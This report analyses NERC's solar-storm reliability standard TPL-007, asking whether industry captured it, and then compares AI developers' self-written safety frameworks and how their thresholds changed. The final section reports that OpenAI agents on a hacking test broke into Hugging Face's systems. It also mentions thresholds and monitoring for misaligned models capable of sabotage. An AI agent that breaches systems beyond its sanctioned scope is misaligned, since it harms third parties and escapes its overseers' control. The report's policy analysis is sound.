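| Finish the first full assessment | 1 January 2023 | 9 years 7 months |
| Finish the repair plan | 1 January 2024 | 10 years 7 months |
| Complete measures without new hardware | 1 January 2026 | 12 years 7 months |
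| Complete hardware repairs | 1 January 2028 | 14 years 7 months |

The process takes 175 months from drafting to repairs. NERC took 20 months to draft TPL-007-1, win the ballot and file the standard, and FERC took another 20 to approve it. Companies then had 75 months to complete their assessments, under a phase-in that NERC proposed and FERC accepted. They have 60 more for planning and repairs, under deadlines that FERC itself chose. The industry's ballots therefore account for little of the delay. If a hundred-year storm has a 1 per cent chance of striking in any given year, the chance of one striking during those 175 months is about 14 per cent.

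In Order 851, FERC told NERC to report how often companies were exceeding their repair deadlines, and why. NERC's *Informational Filing of North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, dated 6 December 2024, reported that no company had asked for an extension. Most companies had had little chance to be late by then, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. A company that finished its plan on the last permitted day had until January 2026 to complete even the measures that need no hardware. NERC had to report this early because FERC had tied the report to the date when the last requirement took effect, not to the date when repairs were due.

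### Readings from real storms

Many of the arguments over the standard were about the amount of current that solar storms had driven through transformers, and the industry held much of the evidence. Its research institute, EPRI, ran a network of 40 monitoring points called SUNBURST, and some grid companies had their own monitors. Critics complained that the owners withheld these readings, making it hard for outsiders to check NERC's models. The Foundation for Resilient Societies wanted the readings published regularly and saw no security risk in releasing measurements of a natural event.

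The trade associations agreed that academic researchers should have the data. In March 2016 they added that the data needed protection, because an attacker might combine it with other information to work out how part of the grid was laid out and running. Hydro One, an Ontario utility, and the Canadian Electricity Association wanted recipients to sign non-disclosure agreements. When asked directly at FERC's technical conference that month, no speaker could give a credible reason for withholding the readings.

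The associations had some reason to worry. The current in a transformer depends on the electric field and on a and b, the two numbers that describe how the network responds, so an outsider with enough current readings and magnetic data from nearby could estimate a and b. But two numbers per transformer reveal little about a network's layout, and outsiders need them to check whether a company has screened its transformers properly.

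FERC found the security argument vague and unsupported. In Order 830 it told NERC to collect current and magnetic field readings from May 2013 on and make them available. A company that wants to keep its readings confidential has to justify this, and FERC suggested that NERC could meet any real concern by waiting perhaps six months before releasing data. NERC's board approved the formal data request in August 2018, almost two years after the order. Measurements of this kind allow research such as Wilkerson's comparison of NERC's scaling factors with the currents of May 2024.

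FERC achieved less on new monitors. It had proposed making companies install them wherever there were gaps in coverage, and the Foundation put the price at as little as $10,000 to $15,000 each. NERC replied that not all companies understood their own weak points well enough to choose good sites. FERC accepted that siting and running the monitors was complicated, and settled for requiring data collection. It wrote in Order 830 that every transmission owner should collect the necessary readings of electric current, unless the owner could show that they would add little or nothing.

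The final standard requires much less than that. The planners for each area must have a process for getting data from at least one current monitor, in their own area or elsewhere in the system they model, and another for getting magnetic data. In 2018 FERC counted 330 transmission owners in the United States but only 65 planning coordinators, the bodies responsible for these areas. A single monitor would satisfy the rule for PJM, whose territory runs from Illinois to New Jersey. That monitor can show whether a model is roughly right at one place, which is a weak check when the electric field can vary so much within a hundred kilometres. FERC nevertheless ruled that NERC had complied with its directive.

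### Audits and penalties

A company can be fined more than $1.5 million per day for each violation. The standard grades violations in two ways to help NERC and the regional bodies set the penalty. A risk factor reflects how much harm breaking a requirement could do to the grid. It is high for network assessments and repair plans, medium for heating studies, and lower for data collection. A severity level reflects how far the company fell short, as the table shows for three of the main duties.

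| Severity level | Time since last benchmark assessment | Required heating studies missed | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Over 60 and up to 64 months | One, or up to 5 per cent | Fails one of five parts |
| Moderate | Up to 68 months | Two, or up to 10 per cent | Fails two parts |
| High | Up to 72 months | Three, or up to 15 per cent | Fails three parts |
| Severe | Over 72 months, or no assessment | More than that | Fails four or five parts, or no plan |

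The five requirements for a repair plan differ greatly in importance. The plan must list the problems and the chosen actions, be ready within a year, and have a timetable that meets the two- and four-year limits. The company must also ask for an extension if it needs one, and send the plan to neighbouring planners and certain others. The severity level would be "lower" both for a plan that failed only because it allowed ten years for a hardware repair and for an excellent plan that the company forgot to send to its neighbours. Enforcement staff can take other facts into account, but the severity levels depend little on whether the company makes the repair.

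A large maximum penalty also does little to deter violations if auditors rarely check for them. Rettig and Fewless, who both work for ReliabilityFirst, Rettig as an auditor, write in *Preparing for geomagnetic storms* that the two solar-storm standards are "not frequently included" in the scope of audits and spot checks. Auditors cannot check everything, and it is sensible to concentrate on rules whose violation causes trouble every year. But that usually means passing over rules about rare disasters, which may need audits more than most. A company that ignores a rule about everyday faults will probably have an outage that exposes it, but it can ignore the solar-storm rules for decades without one.

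In 2025, however, NERC and the regional bodies made TPL-007-4 a focus area for monitoring as part of their work on extreme weather. They singled out five requirements, including the benchmark assessment and its repair plans, but not the heating studies or the supplemental assessments. Companies must keep records of a repair plan for five years or until they finish the work, whichever is longer, so even a late audit could uncover a violation.

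### The first assessments and the storm of May 2024

Outsiders cannot easily learn how many companies failed the first assessments and had to plan repairs. A company sends its plan to its reliability coordinator, neighbouring planners and any company named in the plan. Others in the industry can ask for a copy if they have a "reliability-related need". A company must submit the plan to NERC or a regional body only when it wants an extension, although auditors can ask to see it. The standard does not require companies to publish their plans, and NERC did not give the number of plans in its 2024 filing on extensions.

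Without the annual totals that Popik and colleagues had asked for, or similar data, the public can't tell whether the standard has led to many repairs or very few. Very few repairs could mean either that the grid was sound or that the test was too easy.

This gap makes it harder to assess NERC's claim that its current standards are sufficient. NERC made that claim when it asked FERC to deny a request for mandatory studies of the grid's vulnerability to solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, as RTO Insider's *TPL-007* reports. More assessments are due in any case, and a company that finished its first on the last permitted day must finish the next by January 2028. In April 2026 PJM was explaining what data it needed on lines, substations and transformers, according to its *TPL-007-4 Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2026).

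The strongest solar storm in two decades hit between 10 and 12 May 2024 and reached G5, the top grade on the scale that forecasters use. The grid remained stable. Some operators reduced power output, following their procedures. Rettig and Fewless write that many operators in their region also respond to storms by postponing maintenance and asking for equipment to be returned to service. By their account, a storm of this size had last struck in January 2005, so many of the people on duty had never dealt with one. The grid's stability is modest evidence for EOP-010-1, which required companies to have procedures ready, though nobody can say what would have happened without them.

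During the May 2024 storm, harmonic filters on a 345-kilovolt line in western Canada disconnected, and harmonics may have contributed to the loss of a 110-kilovolt line and a 138-kilovolt capacitor bank. The latter two are below the 200-kilovolt limit that the Foundation for Resilient Societies had objected to. The grid kept running without them, which fits NERC's view that effects at these voltages are real but small. A stronger storm might trip much more of this lower-voltage equipment at once.

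The currents were large but well below the 75 amperes per phase at which TPL-007 requires a heating study. Hutchins (2024), in *The 1989 Blackout*, reported 100 amperes in the neutral of a Bonneville Power Administration transformer. The neutral connects the transformer to earth and carries the current of all three phases, so this is about 33 amperes per phase.

Surviving the May 2024 storm is weak evidence that the grid would survive the benchmark storm, because grids collapse abruptly, as Quebec's did. A grid that could withstand a storm three times as strong as that one and a grid that would collapse in a storm only one and a half times as strong would both have stayed up in May 2024, perhaps with the same scattered alarms and trips. The outcome therefore can't show which of them the American grid resembles. It is evidence that the grid wouldn't collapse in a storm that comes about once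 in twenty years, but the standard is about a storm that comes once in a hundred. The storm's G5 label doesn't strengthen the evidence, because G5 is the top grade and has no upper limit, so it includes far stronger storms.

The storm came four months after the deadline for writing repair plans and more than three and a half years before the deadline for installing hardware, so it did not test the repairs.

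## Did industry capture the standard?

The solar-storm record has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have shaped the standard to suit themselves, which would be capture. The people involved may have disagreed in good faith about a danger they had little data on. Or the result may follow from the law, which lets the regulated companies draft standards and leaves FERC to object. These explanations overlap, because letting companies draft standards also gives them the chance to serve their own interests. But they lead to different expectations.

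- If companies captured the standard, drafts should have loosened without new evidence, nearly all the errors should save companies money, and FERC should have given way even on questions that need no engineering.
- If people disagreed honestly, the errors should fall in both directions, and experts with no stake should be divided too.
- If the law is responsible, drafts should have loosened until two-thirds of the weighted vote supported them, and FERC should have prevailed mainly where it gave a specific order. Other NERC standards should show the same pattern.

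### Who wrote it

Popik and colleagues complained, correctly, that everyone on the drafting team except one scientist represented the industry. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2013-03 (Geomagnetic Disturbance) Standard Drafting Team* (2014) list eight members shortly before the final vote, not counting NERC's own staff. Seven worked for grid companies: PJM, Southern Company, Georgia Transmission, Dominion, NextEra, Hydro One and American Electric Power. The eighth was Antti Pulkkinen of NASA. FERC staff attended as observers. The team that wrote the next version also had members from Hydro-Québec and the federal Bonneville Power Administration, according to NERC's *Project 2013-03 GMD Mitigation Meeting Notes* (2017).

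The roster shows that companies had the opportunity to shape the standard, but not that they misused it. Pulkkinen and Emanuel Bernabeu, the member from Dominion, had co-written the study with the highest of the main estimates of the hundred-year peak, 20 V/km, yet they helped choose the lower figure for the standard. Pulkkinen also questioned NERC's ground models in a 2016 hazard study he co-wrote, which makes it hard to see him as captured by the industry.

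A gap in the team's knowledge may have mattered more than its loyalties. Nobody on the 2014 roster came from the US Geological Survey, and when a Florida company questioned the ground model for its area, the team referred the technical details to the survey. The ground factors caused most of the benchmark's error. Some were too high and others too low, which looks much more like ignorance than self-interest.

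### Which way the drafts moved

Most of the changes the team made without an order from FERC helped companies. The team raised the heating threshold from 15 to 75 amperes, gave companies more time to comply, and later lowered the peak of the supplemental storm from 17 V/km in a working draft to 12 V/km. The changes that made the standard stricter, including repair deadlines and the supplemental storm itself, followed FERC's orders. The main exception is the original benchmark of 8 V/km, which was the top of the team's range.

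This pattern is evidence that honest disagreement doesn't fully explain the changes. If the engineers had only been uncertain, more of their revisions should have made the standard stricter. But we can't tell from the pattern whether the cause was capture or the effect of the law. When a draft needs two-thirds approval in a vote dominated by companies, it will tend to lose whatever companies dislike, even if every voter is sincere. An engineer who believes a threshold is needlessly low will vote the same way as a manager who wants to save money.

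In December 2014 the team reviewed the last round of comments in two calls, scheduled for five hours in total, and made no substantive changes. It rejected an alternative heating threshold because the commenters had not supported it with technical data. Yet the team had raised the threshold only two months after saying it lacked the data for a higher figure, so it seems to have demanded more evidence from others than from itself. It was also short of time, since the final ballot opened the day after the second call and the standard was due at FERC seven weeks later. It rejected requests from companies as well as critics, including some power plant owners who wanted a longer table of heating limits.

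The next version, TPL-007-2, won 72.67 per cent of the weighted vote at its first ballot and 73.35 per cent at its last, according to NERC's *Summary of Development History and Complete Record of Development* (2018). Most NERC drafts fail their first ballot, so companies were willing to vote for a stricter rule once FERC had ordered one. But where FERC's order was open to interpretation, the draft followed the less strict one. FERC had written that NERC should consider extensions of repair deadlines case by case, and the draft let companies extend their own deadlines. FERC had to issue another order to change that.

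### Complaints about procedure

The Foundation for Resilient Societies also accused NERC of denying critics due process. It appealed within NERC, and a second-level panel issued a decision in August 2015 (NERC, 2015). The Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, later told FERC that the drafting team had broken NERC's own manual by failing to collect data on storm currents and transformer failures. It also alleged that the Los Alamos review and a presentation on ground conductivity had been kept from the public.

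FERC rejected these complaints in January 2017, finding no evidence that the team had broken NERC's rules. The allegation of secrecy was wrong, because the two documents had been in FERC's public files since September 2015 and a scientist behind each had taken part in the agency's technical conference.

The critics had a stronger complaint about data that the industry withheld. According to Popik and colleagues, the industry's research institute, EPRI, had electrical current readings going back to 1991 but kept nearly all of them confidential, and NERC did not use them for the standard. FERC replied that it had no authority over EPRI, because EPRI does not own, operate or use the grid. It also declined to make NERC collect readings from before May 2013, citing the burden, though it encouraged NERC to gather what it could. NERC could therefore follow every procedural rule while its critics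 lacked the evidence to test its numbers, which gave the industry an advantage whether or not anyone planned it.

### Whose side FERC took

The table lists twelve of the main disputes. In each, NERC or the trade associations defended the position in the second column.

| Dispute | Position of NERC or the trade associations | FERC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Having a standard at all | Too early | Rejected |
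| Equipment below 200 kilovolts | Leave it out | Accepted |
| Power plant operators in the operating rule | Leave them out | Accepted |
| Size of the benchmark | 8 V/km | Accepted |
| Benchmark based only on regional averages | Sound | Rejected |
| Latitude factor | Keep it | Accepted, with more research |
| Heating threshold | 75 amperes | Accepted, with more research |
| New monitors to fill gaps in coverage | Don't require them | Accepted |
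| Fixed deadlines for repairs | Unnecessary or risky | Rejected |
| Storm current readings | Protect them | Rejected |
| Repairs for the supplemental storm | Optional | Rejected |
| Extensions of repair deadlines | Companies decide | Rejected |

FERC accepted the industry's position six times and rejected it six times. The exact count depends on how one divides the disputes, and NERC itself sided with FERC on the first. But a captured regulator would hardly have ruled against the industry so often.

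FERC accepted NERC's numbers and its technical limits on what the standard covers. It mostly overruled the industry on duties, dates and disclosure, which a lawyer can judge as well as an engineer. The clear exception is averaging, a technical question on which FERC overruled NERC and could quote a journal article by members of the drafting team. This pattern roughly fits the law, which requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. The industry therefore had the most influence over the numbers, which largely determine how many transformers anyone has to examine.

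FERC denied both sides' requests to reconsider Order 830. The Edison Electric Institute worried that companies would have to redo work once NERC revised the benchmark, and FERC called this concern premature. The Foundation wanted a safety factor that would multiply the expected field by two to four. FERC called such a factor arbitrary and said that research would provide a better basis for improvements. Engineers often add a margin because research has not settled a question, which weakens FERC's answer. But 8 V/km already exceeded 5.77 V/km, the upper limit of the team's confidence interval.

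### The critics' own interests

Some critics also stood to gain. Emprimus sold equipment that blocks induced current, and Kappenman earned a living by analysing storms. The Foundation is a non-profit, but it also wanted to protect the grid from electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon that explodes high above the earth. William Harris, one of Popik's co-authors, wrote in a 2017 cover letter to their comments that a higher and more uniform benchmark could also have given significant protection against such an attack. Harris and George Baker, the third co-author, had both advised a congressional commission on that threat. They therefore had a reason to want a high benchmark regardless of the risk from solar storms.

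Resilient Societies (2017) called the finished standard "scientifically-unvalidated". That is too harsh a judgment of the storm size the standard assumes. Roodman, who had no stake in the outcome, found this benchmark conservative in most places, while the Los Alamos reviewers thought it too low for local peaks and doubted its latitude factor. Honest disagreement is a good explanation for a dispute that also divided independent reviewers. The heating threshold had less outside support. C. T. Gaunt, the engineer who had studied the South African transformer failures, wanted the original 15 amperes.

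The threshold is therefore the best candidate for capture. Raising it clearly saved companies work, and the timing of the ballots makes it likely that their influence led to the increase. But nobody has established how often transformers fail below 75 amperes, so there is no evidence that the public needed a lower threshold. If transformers almost never fail below that level, the change the companies pushed for happened to be right.

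### The argument about NERC's governance

Macey and colleagues blame NERC's structure. A large utility that owns power plants and lines and also sells electricity can vote in several of NERC's ten segments. They calculate that the major utilities have votes in as many as five, which effectively gives them a veto. Industry representatives also elect NERC's trustees, though the law requires the board to be independent.

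In 2023, by their count, five segments had between 34 and 125 voters each: transmission owners, generators, utilities that serve customers, marketers, and utilities that only distribute power. Under the weighting rule, each of these segments had a weight of 1. The other five segments had 26 voters between them, and each voter added 0.1, so the total weight was 7.6. Large users, small users and government bodies had 11 of those 26 voters, or about 14 per cent of the total weight if everyone voted. Blocking a draft takes more than a third of the weight, so these three groups could not block a weak draft on their own, but any three of the five large segments could block a strict one by voting together.

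Macey and colleagues suggest giving public representatives perhaps a third of the seats on the board, changing the segments, and setting up an independent committee to review NERC's work. Their bolder proposal is for FERC to draft the standards, with NERC advising.

There is a good case for keeping the present model, and Macey and colleagues make much of it themselves. Grid companies employ the engineers who know how the equipment behaves, and FERC has trouble matching their pay. Companies are also more likely to follow rules they consider workable. And NERC's standards cross borders. NERC has agreements with utility regulators in the Canadian provinces, which do not accept the authority of the US government, and Mexico has put NERC standards into its grid code. This is an advantage for solar storms, which can affect both sides of a border at once. Macey and colleagues think new agreements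 could let Canada adopt rules written by FERC, but those agreements would still have to be negotiated.

Industry's expertise is a strong reason to let it write the rules on transformers and network models, but a much weaker one for the rules on solar storms and geology, where most of the experts are space physicists and geologists outside the industry. A drafting team with more of these scientists could have supplied that knowledge without any change in the law.

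A standard written by FERC would probably not have been much stricter either. FERC suggested 20 V/km in 2015 but backed away from it after the Los Alamos review, and FERC itself chose the four-year limit for hardware repairs. A FERC draft would probably have had repair deadlines from the start, though, and it might have kept the 15-ampere threshold, since it would not have had to pass a ballot.

### The comparison with winter freezing

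Thin data cannot explain NERC's delay in requiring power plants to prepare for cold weather. Freezing temperatures had already knocked out plants in the South in 2011 and 2014, whereas the danger from solar storms had to be extrapolated from two decades of magnetic readings. Macey and colleagues write that FERC repeatedly recommended mandatory winter preparation and that NERC and its regional bodies demurred. No binding standard required it when the February 2021 freeze arrived. The resulting blackout affected about 10 million people in Texas, and estimates of the storm's economic damage range from $80 billion to $130 billion. FERC approved cold-weather standards later that year.

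A binding rule would have been worth having, even though it would not have prevented all of this. It would have addressed cold damage at the plants themselves, which accounted for 53 per cent of the lost generation. Frozen gas wells and pipelines also cut off fuel, and NERC has no authority over those.

The law doesn't excuse the delay, because FERC could have ordered a winter standard. It ordered one for solar storms in May 2013, the same year NERC dropped its winter project, even though solar storms had never caused a major blackout in the United States. For winter weather, which had already caused blackouts, FERC made recommendations. The difference in results suggests that much depends on whether FERC uses its power to order standards.

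Companies also had a stronger financial motive to resist a rule on winter weather than one on solar storms. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers and earn a return on it, and FERC had confirmed that companies could recover prudent spending on the solar-storm standard. A power plant that competes on price can't count on recovering such costs. If it spends money on insulation and its rivals don't, its costs rise and it may sell less power. Capture is therefore a more plausible explanation of the winter case, though the committee that ranked extreme weather as a low priority may still have believed that it was one.

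### The comparison with cybersecurity

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 professionals who had worked with NERC's cybersecurity standards. The interviews took place between May and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. Nineteen participants had put the standards into practice, eleven had helped draft standards and eight had worked as auditors; many had done more than one of these jobs. Two researchers coded the answers independently and compared results. Participants were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the interviews can identify problems but can't establish how common they are in the industry.

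Seventeen of the 22 said that seeking consensus is inherently slow. Seven said that reliance on volunteers held up the drafting. Six doubted the expertise of some drafters, and one of them suggested that companies were sending the people they could most easily spare. Six wanted more people from utilities on the teams, and one of these had served on a team made up mostly of vendors. A vendor majority is a different imbalance from the one on the solar-storm team, and it could push a standard the other way, because vendors may sell what companies need to comply.

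Four participants described conflicts of interest. One, who had worked on drafting, said that people from small utilities with low-risk equipment joined teams just to keep that equipment out of a standard. This is a more direct account of motive than anything in the solar-storm record, but it is one person's view of what others wanted.

Most of the study suggests that companies did not simply write themselves easy rules. Fourteen participants complained that the standards allow no mistakes, and one said that a company which installs 99.9 per cent of its software patches on time is still in violation. Another knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit. An industry in full control of its rules would probably not have chosen such demanding ones. But strict rules can also be outdated, and Sahin and colleagues heard that requirements for short, complex passwords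 had stayed in force after security experts came to prefer longer, simpler ones.

Hackers probe utilities every day, so a company with weak defences may soon find out. FERC has also pressed hard on cybersecurity, and participants noted that a network-monitoring standard it ordered took only about a year to develop. Neither attackers nor everyday failures expose a lenient solar-storm rule. Together, the cases suggest that the law's division of labour makes NERC slow and inclined to compromise, and that how strict its standards are depends heavily on outside pressure.

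### Motive and effect

The ballots and drafts record what companies voted for and when the text changed, but not why people voted as they did. Proving bad faith would take something like internal messages in which engineers admitted that 75 amperes was unsafe, and published comments are unlikely to contain such admissions. The absence of such proof doesn't clear the companies, since people who benefit from a belief often hold it sincerely.

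Motive matters for choosing a remedy. The voting rules need to change if companies knowingly weakened the standard, while the drafting team needs geologists and better data if it lacked knowledge. But nobody has to settle the question before making both changes. The standard doesn't require a heating study for a transformer that would carry 60 amperes in the benchmark storm, whether the team chose the 75-ampere threshold out of greed, worry about the workload or real confidence in its models. If that transformer fails in a storm, customers will lose power regardless of the team's motive.

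Similarly, FERC must by law judge whether a standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest, not its writers' motives. Critics' accusations of secrecy and broken procedure led to no changes, but FERC did order one in response to evidence that the science of averaging was immature.

Outsiders still lack the data to judge the standard's effect. When the Foundation asked FERC to require yearly disclosure of protective measures, FERC saw no need. It said that a company that found a transformer vulnerable would have to write a repair plan, and that FERC, NERC and the regional bodies could count the transformers in those plans. But the plans don't have to include a transformer that would overheat while the network stayed up, so the count could leave it out.

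## Safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves

Each AI safety framework covers a single company, which writes the text, runs the tests and decides whether it has complied. The company can change a threshold in its framework whenever its leaders or its board agree, whereas a utility that wants to change the 75-ampere threshold has to persuade a drafting team, win a weighted ballot and wait for FERC's approval.

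METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers write safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first that September, OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress for the Paris meeting and cited its existing framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a published policy.

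### What triggers a safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. The table lists each framework's capability thresholds and what the company says it will do at each one.

| Company and risk | Threshold | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as today's |
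| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | The model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish the model's abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring in place |
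| Anthropic, automated research | The model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, and get outside review |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
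| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a dangerous agent without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use |
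| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt, as above |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Strong security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | The model outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt, as above |

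OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more harm than the Texas freeze of 2021 caused. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks.

Anyone with the network data can check the grid's threshold of 75 amperes per phase, but all of these thresholds require judgment. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. It can then add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts. Whatever the score, an internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation.

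Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. It writes that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which its staff argue how dangerous its models are. Anthropic has a good reason for doing this, because it found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. But an outsider who disagrees with a decision can rarely show that it broke the company's own rule.

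At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, only when their case depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Any changes they propose to the policy need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust first.

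Outsiders can comment at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they can't stop a release. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them and they are available. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the Risk Report omits too much for readers to judge it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements.

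Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, also starts from levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company has since added harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind describes testing for these levels throughout a model's life, preparing safeguards in advance, and involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". The September 2025 version also called for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control, before the release of a model that had reached one of the levels.

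The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a stricter security standard for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or private groups. It calls the new governance section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

### Promises that depend on rivals

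The most important change in any of the three frameworks concerns Anthropic's promise to pause development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause if a model was about to become too capable for its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

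Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. It argued that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

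Two promises to delay remain, and both have conditions:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

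Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. "Highly capable" also means that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, so a model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would trigger neither promise. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These are real limits, but if every developer followed the same rule, the safeguards of the least careful one would become the minimum for all of them.

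The economic argument behind these clauses is sound. A solar-storm standard binds all the companies it covers, so a utility doesn't fall behind its competitors by complying. A developer that restricts only itself may fall behind. But the company making the argument also benefits from it, and the public has to rely on that company's judgement of how careful its rivals are.

### Thresholds that moved

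On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which then no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That explanation is plausible, but the timing of the change resembles that of NERC's decision to raise the heating threshold between two ballots.

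The threshold for automated research has moved more. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public changelog that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The threshold is now met if a model can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

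This is a much higher bar, but the new policy has a separate threshold for the risk of misaligned models, which applies as soon as sabotage is plausible. Under the old threshold, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with that risk.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the research threshold again. Its example measures progress as growth in computing power multiplied by growth in efficiency. If each triples in a year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold progress (9 × 9). If progress without AI's help slowed to threefold a year and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the pace (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold would not be crossed under the July text. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and here progress would only be holding steady. It concedes that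 the threshold has been hard to define.

OpenAI's main revision, in April 2025, both tightened and loosened its framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements. It made self-improvement a tracked risk in its own right and required safeguards against misaligned models inside the company. It stopped tracking persuasion, on the grounds that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed remedies across society. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a need for wider remedies did not excuse OpenAI from doing its own part.

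Five months later Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that version 3.0 introduced a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing it for the company, described the revision as a broader and more refined assessment of risk. The two companies have similar commercial interests, so their different choices suggest that honest disagreement explains some of these changes.

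Anthropic has also tightened its procedures. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring public notice of each omission from a Risk Report, but it also stopped promising the complete report to all regular-clearance staff. It now promises the complete report to at least 200 employees.

### OpenAI rates Astra as Critical

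On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It had also gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold depends on the word "hardened", which the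 framework doesn't define, so the company could probably have justified a lower rating. It chose the stricter one despite the extra cost and delay.

It is harder to establish what the rating required. Under a literal reading of the framework, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the detailed safeguards in the appendices are for High models, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

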